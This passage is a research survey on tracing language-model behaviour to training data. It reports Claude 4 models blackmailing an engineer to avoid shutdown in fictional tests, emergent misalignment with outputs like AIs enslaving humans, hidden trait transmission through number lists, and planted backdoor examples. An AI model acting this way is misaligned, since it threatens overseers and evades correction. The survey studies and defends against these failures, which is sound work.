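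Facts about subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world transferred worst, at 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for the rest. Their typical subject appeared 284 times in the English data, compared with 196,000 times for the other facts. When the wrong answers were chosen at random, the Persian-related facts scored higher, at 55.2% compared with 48.7%. A Persian name is enough to pick out an Iranian city from a random list, so the easier test partly measured whether the model recognised the name as Persian. The results might differ for a larger model or for a language that shares an alphabet with English.

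### Describing a dataset in words

All these experiments began with a hypothesis. But a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on 100,000 preference pairs, each marking the better of two answers, may have no idea what the chatbot will learn from them. Reading enough pairs to notice every pattern would take a person far too long.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the patterns automatically. A program turns both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other to get a list of numbers representing how they differ. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few features, learns 32 features for the dataset and uses about four for each pair. A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A regression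 estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

Before the last step, the method tests each description. Another language model judges which answer in each of 300 new pairs fits the description better. If its judgements don't correlate with the feature's actual values, the method discards the description.

Human preferences differed widely across seven datasets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the people who judged answers for two other datasets disliked them. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, headings and lists raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. A developer who mixes several datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

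Movva and colleagues checked the descriptions in three further ways. First, they measured how well the features predicted which answer people chose, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features scored 0.672, and a model trained only to predict the choices scored 0.766. Second, they compared the features with reasons that annotators had written down. At least one of the features active in a pair matched the annotator's reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for inactive features. Third, three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features as helpful.

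Movva and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that a feature *caused* people's choices, but they argue that a model can learn a pattern from the data whether or not it was the annotators' real reason. The best evidence for that comes from retraining a model on changed data to test a property that nobody had to think of in advance. They relabelled the LMArena examples in which people had voted against refusals of harmful requests, and the resulting model's score on a safety test rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

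*Inverse Constitutional AI* produces rules instead of features. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) work back from the judgements to the principles. A language model suggests rules that would explain the choice in each pair of answers, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each rule predicts the actual choice. The best rules form the constitution.

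A constitution can be validated by giving it to a language model and measuring how many of the original choices the model can reconstruct. In the first tests, on artificial data with known rules such as preferring cats to dogs, the constitutions often came close to those rules. A harder test used real human choices with every label reversed, so that the worse answer counted as better. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With one derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of choices it hadn't seen. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a low score may reflect a weak judge as well as a bad constitution.

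Good reconstruction also doesn't single out one explanation. If the polite answers in a dataset are usually the longer ones, "choose the polite answer" and "choose the longer answer" will reconstruct the choices about equally well. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student picked Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet, but the choice alone fits both reasons.

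A program can tell people what it has inferred from each of their choices and let them correct it. In two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, these corrections made predictions of new choices more accurate. This isn't possible for old datasets whose annotators are unavailable. For those datasets, the only way to separate politeness from length is to find or create pairs in which the more polite option isn't also the longer one.

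### Which texts change behaviour beyond the trained cases

A property can also matter by changing how far a model generalises. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in tests built around fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds emails that it could use for blackmail. Other tests offered a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often it misbehaved across the three tests:

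| Additional training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row closely resembled the test, and the assistant behaved well in all of them, but they helped only a little. The reasons given for good behaviour seem to have mattered more than the behaviour itself. The advice data support this, since they worked as well with a fraction of the text, even though the user faces the dilemma in those examples and the assistant only talks about it.

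The advice data was edited in several steps, and leaving out one step at a time showed which ones mattered. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without that step and 2% without an earlier step that improved the users' questions.

On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not elsewhere, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

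Training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, even though these texts weren't conversations and the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In line with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

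The experiments show that these datasets changed the model's behaviour, but they don't fully isolate the property responsible. To get answers with more reasoning, the team gave the model that wrote them extra instructions. The best of these also told it to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and any of these differences could have contributed. In the first test of the stories, the comparison model skipped that stage of training, so the effect could have come from the stories' message or from training on more fiction. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the characters' psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

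### Traits with no readable trace

In all these cases, a person could read the data and see what the model might learn from them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that models can also learn things a person couldn't see in the data, and called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it is more likely to say "cat".

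Neither a keyword search nor a careful reader would find cats in this dataset, so no description of it would mention them. Data other than numbers can also transmit traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed through eight new kinds of training task. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions, although it remained far worse than the teacher.

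The effect depends heavily on which models are involved. Early results suggested that it requires a teacher and student built from the same base model, and *Beyond Owls* found no transfer of letter counting between different ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with thousands of small students trained on numbers. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and by how much the median student in that group exceeded its own control:

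| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The results in the lower rows are still well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared origin, though a shared origin makes it much stronger. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary text.

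Researchers disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so full training may prevent it in some models but doesn't in all.

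The prompt used in testing also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instructions in every example. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the same instructions were present and 13% when they were absent. A test that leaves out those instructions could easily miss the trait.

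Number frequencies alone can carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference for Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% for OLMo models, so more of the signal for OLMo must lie in how the numbers follow one another. Someone could have an exact table of the frequencies and still not know that they make a model like cats.

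An investigator can detect such a cause by comparing students trained on numbers from teachers with and without the trait, as Tang and colleagues did. But the investigator has to suspect the teacher first. For text written by an AI, the provenance record should therefore include which model wrote it, how that model was trained and what instructions it had.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that could help when those instructions are missing. It searches for a prompt that would explain the numbers, and approximately recovers the teacher's prompt. It works even on data that barely changed the Llama models trained on it, so a dataset can contain evidence of a trait without passing the trait on.

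Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied models' activations to find out why some traits transfer and others don't. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. Undoing that shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the original model's activations didn't make it favour those animals, and students didn't learn to prefer them from the numbers either.

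## Linking training data to concepts and components inside a model

Researchers can ask which training examples pushed a model's internal activity in a particular direction, rather than which examples made one reply more probable. Blank and colleagues linked some of these directions to preferences for certain animals.

Linking training data to concepts and components inside a model is most useful when the model's behaviour looks nothing like the data. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that a chatbot had answered with insecure code (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The model then gave malicious answers to selected non-coding questions 20% of the time, saying for example that AIs should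 enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

In two control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become malicious, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent the code suggests matters more than the code itself. Searching the 6,000 programs for keywords from the remark about enslaving humans would find nothing useful. An influence function could rank the programs by their effect on the loss on one particular sentence, but that loss depends on the sentence's wording as well as its malice.

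### Directions, probes and features

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A concept direction is another list of the same length, and its dot product with the activations measures how strongly the concept is present. If the lists had only two numbers and the direction for "malicious" were (0.8, 0.6), activations of (5, 2) would score 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and activations of (1, 0) would score 0.8.

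One way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. Another is to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a text shows the concept, and use its weights as the direction. Both methods require someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to describe preference data, can find many directions, or *features*, in the activations without being given a concept, and people then work out what each one represents.

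An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the model may never use that information. Madsen and colleagues cite probes that picked up features that were merely encoded in the representations of the words and played no part in the model's predictions. A stronger test is *steering*, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Even that isn't conclusive, because a direction that can push the model towards a behaviour need not be the one the model normally relies on. (Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model with named concepts built in.)

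In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used steering to find out what changes inside GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for some of its pretraining text. Then they ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, selected 1,000 features whose activation had risen, and steered the model with each. Ten of these features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Adding the direction of one of them, called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

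To interpret a feature, Wang and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it most. Those texts show what the feature responds to but not where it came from, since a text can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Similarly, a page can state a fact without being where the model learned it.

Directions for character traits, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), are called *persona vectors*. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the vectors for different traits were already distinct at the earliest checkpoints it examined, though they kept changing before they settled. For the language model Apertus, the earliest checkpoint examined came after 210 billion of 15 trillion training tokens. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore probably strengthens a trait that the model could already represent. If so, ranking the fine-tuning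 examples can explain why the trait became dominant, but not how the model first learned it.

### From a concept back to the examples

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence formula but replace its target. Instead of the loss on an answer, the target is *v* · *a*(*x*), where *v* is the concept direction and *a*(*x*) is the model's activations on a test input *x*. If *g*_v is the gradient of this target, removing a training example *z* changes it by about (1/*n*) *g*_v · H⁻¹*g*_z. That number is negative for an example that strengthens the concept. Flipping the sign and dropping 1/*n*, which is the same for every example, gives a score that is higher for examples that strengthen the concept more:

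Concept Influence of *z* = −*g*_v · H⁻¹*g*_z

(Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign when they write this formula, although their general influence formula includes it.)

This still takes a very long gradient for every training example. The shortcut starts from the fact that the parameters before a given layer can affect the loss only through that layer's activations. Each gradient therefore splits into two parts. Let *d* be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and let J be a table of how much each activation changes when each parameter changes. Then *g*_z is Jᵀ*d*, with J computed on the training example, and *g*_v is Jᵀ*v*, with J computed on the test input. (Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.)

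The formula now gets simpler in four steps:

1. Ignore the curvature by treating H as 1. The score becomes −*v* · M*d*, where M is the test input's J times the training example's Jᵀ.
2. Treat M as 1 too. The score becomes −*v* · *d*, which contains no gradients with respect to parameters.
3. Estimate −*d*, the direction in which the activations have to move to make the training answer more probable. It is roughly the activations for the training answer minus the activations for the answer that the model gives now. The score becomes *v* · [*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)].
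4. Leave out the model's own answer. The score becomes *v* · *a*(training answer), a plain dot product.

The third step gives the *projection difference*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 in their work on persona vectors. The fourth step gives what Kowal and colleagues call the *vector filter*.

The second step makes the boldest assumption. M describes how a parameter change that shifts the activations on a training example shifts them on the test input, and treating M as 1 assumes that the shift carries over unchanged. There is some evidence that this is roughly right for emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on test prompts.

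The fourth step can change the ranking, as in this example with the "malicious" direction (0.8, 0.6):

| Training answer | Its activations | Activations of the model's own answer | Projection difference | Plain dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a crime novel | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | 0 | 5.2 |
| Harmful medical advice | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The dot product ranks the crime novel summary first because its subject is malicious. But the model would already have written much the same one, so training on it changes little. The projection difference correctly ranks the medical advice first.

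### Does the cheaper score still work?

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Parameter gradients and curvature |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds | Parameter gradients and curvature |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | Activations, plus the model's own answer to every training prompt |
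| Vector filter (plain dot product) | 57 seconds | Activations only |

The first two figures exclude the time needed to estimate the curvature, so the real gap is larger. The last two methods also work on a model that has not yet been fine-tuned, so a developer can use them to screen a dataset before training on it.

To test the rankings, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the answers were flawed. The flaws were biased political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model score the retrained models' answers for malice or sycophancy.

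Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially weakened the trait every time. For malice in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The projection difference and the dot product were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the mathematics mistakes, the dot product sometimes failed completely, probably because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious even if training on it has a bad effect. No method was best in every case. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice.

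A small part of the data could account for most of the effect. Fine-tuning Qwen on the whole insecure-code dataset gave a malice score near 1 out of 100, but fine-tuning it on only the most influential examples gave scores about ten times as high.

One of Qwen's answers shows why the choice of target matters. It recommended violent revenge, but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The team grouped the training examples by the sparse-autoencoder features they activated, then added up the influence of each group. With the ordinary influence function, the highest-scoring groups were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. With Concept Influence, they were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which are more relevant to what was wrong with the answer.

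The plain dot product did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the dot product rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the malice score only to 0.8. Malice generally rose with the amount of data, so some of this reduction in malice may come from training on less data.

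Another way to save computation is to keep *d*, the gradient with respect to the activations, and drop the concept direction. Li and colleagues used a method of this kind to find planted backdoor examples. It represents each example by the activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the answer, then compares examples by cosine similarity. When harmful examples were hidden in the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B, they made up 99.6% of the method's top 100, compared with 42.5% for LESS. This test checks only whether a method finds the planted examples, and examples of the same kind can differ a great deal in their effect. The gradients can also be used to identify the words that matter most in an example.

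### Some bad advice does more harm than other bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much they differ. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time, using three of Wang and colleagues' datasets, which contain bad advice about careers, education and car maintenance. Their influence estimates contrasted the model's malicious answers with its acceptable ones. For each change to the data, they retrained the model 12 times with different seeds and data orders.

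After fine-tuning on the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. These are the approximate rates after removing a fifth of the examples:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | 47% |

WildGuard, the safety classifier that performed well in Jiao and colleagues' tests, correctly classified all the advice here as unsafe, but its confidence was a poor predictor of which examples did the most damage.

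The increase in the third row is surprising, since every example removed was bad advice. The low-influence examples seem to dilute the others. Many low-influence examples are merely unhelpful, such as an answer that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The most influential examples are more brazen. One tells a user to explain an employment gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The low-influence examples can still cause harm, though, since a model trained only on them became misaligned.

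The scores were informative across most of their range. When the team sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each, misalignment mostly fell from one group to the next. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top group than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the bottom group. Part of this difference reflects how well the models learned to give bad advice, since training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

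When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard was much better at telling the two apart than influence estimates based on EK-FAC. It scored 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's, even though EK-FAC's included less of the bad advice. A developer who only wants to clean a dataset can use the classifier, but influence estimates are more useful for explaining why a model turned out as it did.

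The explanation applies mainly to the model it came from. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two topics it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so variation between runs doesn't fully explain the disagreement between models. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models had an effect in the same direction, but usually a smaller one than using OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families.

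Paulo and colleagues also looked for what the influential examples have in common. Another language model rated each example for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and the vulnerability of the user. Overconfidence and wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the model less than choosing them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about which property is responsible. It may be one that a reader couldn't notice. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that lists of numbers from a misaligned model can pass on misalignment, even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, are removed.

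### An audit of OLMo 2

In most of these experiments, the researchers had themselves added the harmful examples to the data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) instead looked for the cause of a fault in a released model, OLMo 2 7B, without knowing in advance what the fault would be.

They examined the stage in which Ai2 trained the model on preference pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Ai2 had built 378,341 pairs automatically. For each prompt, it collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and an answer picked at random from the rest became the rejected one.

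To compare a preference pair with a change in a model's behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri computed a vector for each. For a test prompt, they ran the answers from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the old answer's average from the new one's. This *behaviour vector* shows how the model's answer changed. For a preference pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's, which shows the direction in which the pair pushes the model. A high cosine similarity between the two vectors means that the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed.

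Next, they calculated the similarities between a few hundred random prompts from real users and a few hundred random pairs. They arranged these in a grid, used a clustering program to put similar rows and columns next to each other, and read the examples in each cluster. In one cluster, the model had learned to put headings in bold, and in another, to give longer replies to short greetings. They confirmed both changes by comparing the two versions of the model on new prompts. The same clusters appeared when they repeated the process with other random samples.

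A third, more worrying cluster contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but complied with afterwards. Many of these requests included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a length limit. In a test with 120 such requests, OLMo 2 7B complied 7.63% of the time. It almost never complied without the added instruction, and before DPO it almost never complied either way. A safety test that uses only plain harmful requests would therefore miss the problem. The 32-billion-parameter version complied more often, about 25% of the time.

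To trace the cause, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts that triggered the failure. Adding this average to the earlier model's activations made the model comply with up to 29% of harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but had little effect on requests without one. The vector was therefore specific to this failure rather than to harmfulness in general.

They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by their similarity to the vector. Many of the top pairs were labelled the wrong way round, so that an answer complying with a harmful request was marked as better than a refusal. The automatic grading had evidently given some of these answers higher marks than the refusals.

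Finally, they changed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the whole DPO stage. They either removed the pairs or swapped their labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. For comparison, they did the same with random pairs, with pairs ranked by LESS, and with pairs ranked by a language model that judged how toxic each answer was. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with the original data:

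| Change and ranking | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Remove, LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Remove, toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Remove, activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Swap, random | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Swap, LESS | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Swap, toxicity judge | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |
| Swap, activations | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |

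With 30,000 pairs, the activation ranking gave the best results, reducing harmful answers by 63% when the pairs were removed and by 78% when their labels were swapped. It was less effective than the other two rankings when only 3,000 pairs were removed. The reported uncertainty covers the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

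Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful answers, though by 35% rather than 78%. One likely reason is that swapping many labels partly cancels the DPO stage, which created the failure. The mathematics scores fit this explanation. DPO had raised the model's score on a set of school problems from 53.8% to 72.5%, and swapping 30,000 labels lowered it to between 68% and 70%, whichever ranking was used. Removing 30,000 pairs had no clear effect on that score. The removal results are therefore better evidence that the activation ranking found the cause, even though swapping reduced the failure more.

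Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with the toxicity judge. These figures don't include the cost of retraining.

The dataset also recorded which model had written each answer, so the researchers could look for a source of the harmful answers. On average, 0.8% of preferred answers were among the top 3,000 pairs, but for InternLM-2.5-20B it was 1.87%. The researchers removed every pair with an answer from any of the four most over-represented models and retrained, which reduced harmful answers to 2.33%. Removing a slightly different four, chosen using a variant of the ranking, reduced the rate to 1.17%, the lowest of all. Removing the four chosen using the toxicity judge gave 3.03%, and removing the four chosen using LESS gave 3.28%. But the researchers didn't compare these results with removing four models at random, and removing the first four took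 out at least a quarter of the dataset.

The audit tested only one failure by retraining. Xiao and Aranguri found another when they applied the clustering step to OLMo 3 7B. On a group of harmful role-play requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after. They didn't retrain OLMo 3 to confirm which preference pairs were responsible.

### Tracing a component to repetitive text

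The target of an influence calculation can also be a component of the model, such as an *attention head*, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some attention heads, called *induction heads*, help the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Priya Raman" appears early in a text and "Priya" appears again later, an induction head makes "Raman" more probable as the next word.

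In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training text that produces induction heads. They changed the influence formula in two ways. First, they made the target a measure of how well the head works: how much it raises the score of the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. Second, they computed gradients and curvature only for the head's own parameters. This makes the calculation much smaller, but it ignores indirect effects, such as text that improves an earlier head that the induction head relies on.

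They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters and scored all the text each model saw in training while the head formed. For the smallest model, that was about a million passages. Very repetitive text scored highest, including LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), XML (a data format full of recurring tags), computer code and database rows. Some of the top passages were meaningless, such as the same four letters repeated over and over. A text-quality filter might well remove them.

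Chen and colleagues then repeated this period of training with changed data. Skipping the most influential passages, about 10% of the total or less, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Skipping or duplicating random passages made almost no difference. Passages chosen as another control, with the same repeated two-word and three-word sequences as the influential ones, had a weaker effect, so the method found more than repetition of short phrases.

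The results carried over between models better than the influence scores for bad advice did. The team had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential passages for the smallest model and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text to the training data made the induction heads in all four models 10% to 16% stronger by the end of the period. For the largest model, patterns from the smallest one worked better than patterns from its own data, which gave an improvement of only 2.6%.

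When the heads formed sooner, the models also got better at using context sooner, and when the heads were delayed, so was this improvement. Chen and colleagues measured use of context by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50. The results support an older theory that induction heads are the basis of learning from context, but they don't prove it, because repetitive text may also teach a model to use context in other ways. Chen and colleagues accept that such hidden causes are possible.

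The heads eventually formed anyway, and were about equally strong whether the researchers had skipped or duplicated the influential passages. They kept developing even when the researchers skipped 95% of all passages during part of this period. The influential passages were also spread evenly through the training data, with no sudden increase just before the heads appeared. Repetitive text therefore affects how quickly a model learns to copy, but no particular passages are necessary. If a chatbot completes a name correctly by copying it from earlier in the conversation, the best explanation based on training data is that repetition is common throughout the text it learned from.

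## Building models whose decisions can be traced to data

The methods so far examine a model after ordinary training. A developer can instead build the model so that one step of its computation refers to training data or readable concepts, or so that the influence of a chosen example can be switched off. Each of these designs makes a particular step traceable but leaves the others as hard to explain as before.

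### A nearest-neighbour vote on top of a network

Wrapper boxes, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2023, leave the final decision to a simple classifier. Suppose a language model has been fine-tuned to recognise toxic statements. The network turns each statement into a list of numbers, and its last layer would normally turn that list into a label. The simple classifier replaces that layer. In the nearest-neighbour version, the training statements with the most similar lists vote on the label, so the neighbours cited to explain a decision did determine this last step.

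The researchers also tried a decision tree, which sorts statements by a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers, and a clustering method, which picks the label of the nearest cluster of training statements. Here are the results on a set of 9,900 human-labelled statements, using the network DeBERTa:

| Final step | Accuracy | Toxic statements caught | Flagged statements that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
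| Original last layer | 82.8% | 73.9% | 70.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| Decision tree | 82.6% | 62.1% | 76.1% |
| Clusters | 82.2% | 69.4% | 71.1% |

The explainable versions are almost as accurate as the original classifier, but the decision tree misses many more toxic statements. It makes up for this with fewer false alarms, which is possible because only about a quarter of the statements are toxic. A moderator might not accept that trade. On a second task with more than half a million sentence pairs, the nearest-neighbour version stayed within one percentage point of the original accuracy for all three networks tested.

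Su and colleagues then looked for training examples whose removal would flip a decision. For the nearest-neighbour method, they always found such a set, but the median set had 211 of the roughly 6,900 statements used for training. The network places statements with the same label close together, so when someone deletes a neighbour, another with the same label usually takes its place, as could happen in the loan files.

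The wrapper box does not explain the network's lists of numbers. The network learned from all the training data which statements to treat as similar. The removal test kept those lists fixed, so the deleted statements still affected the result through them. If a badly labelled batch had taught the network to place harmless statements about one religion next to toxic ones, the wrapper box would show the toxic neighbours but not the batch responsible.

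### Prototypes inside a language model

A vote among stored examples suits a choice between two or three labels, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and its training data may contain billions of passages. *Prototype* models instead compare the input with a limited number of learned patterns, each meant to represent a cluster of similar training examples. *ProtoLens* (2025) reports that its prototype-based text classifier outperformed both older prototype models and ordinary models on several benchmarks.

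*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Its design, PRISM, comes from researchers at Harvard and Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. In an ordinary language model, the last layer calculates a score for every possible next token from a list of numbers called the final hidden state. PRISM measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each prototype, and keeps only the few most similar. It multiplies each of these by its similarity and adds the results. The part of the hidden state that this sum doesn't account for is called the *residual*.

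In one test, the model had to continue a children's story in which a boy learns that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little". A prototype for practical actions mainly supported "help", and a prototype for set phrases mainly supported "bit". To see how the scores split, suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the two prototypes are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their similarities to the hidden state are 0.6 and 0.8, so they contribute (2.4, 0) and (0, 3.2), and the residual is (0.6, 0.8). If the last layer scores "help" as the first number plus half the second, and "bit" the other way round, the scores are:

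| Part of the hidden state | "help" | "bit" |
|---|---|---|
| Practical-action prototype | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Set-phrase prototype | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The totals equal what the last layer would calculate directly from (3, 4), because the last layer only multiplies and adds. This would be true for any way of splitting the hidden state, but it is hard to make the pieces meaningful.

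PRISM keeps its prototypes close to real tokens by adding two penalties during training. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar token in the current batch of text, and the other pulls every token towards its most similar prototype. The penalties raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest match in held-out stories from 0.18 to 0.99, while the model's loss barely changed, from 1.244 to 1.251. For example, when the next word was "cake", the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" in the model trained without the penalties, and "cake", "pastry" and "dessert" in the model trained with them.

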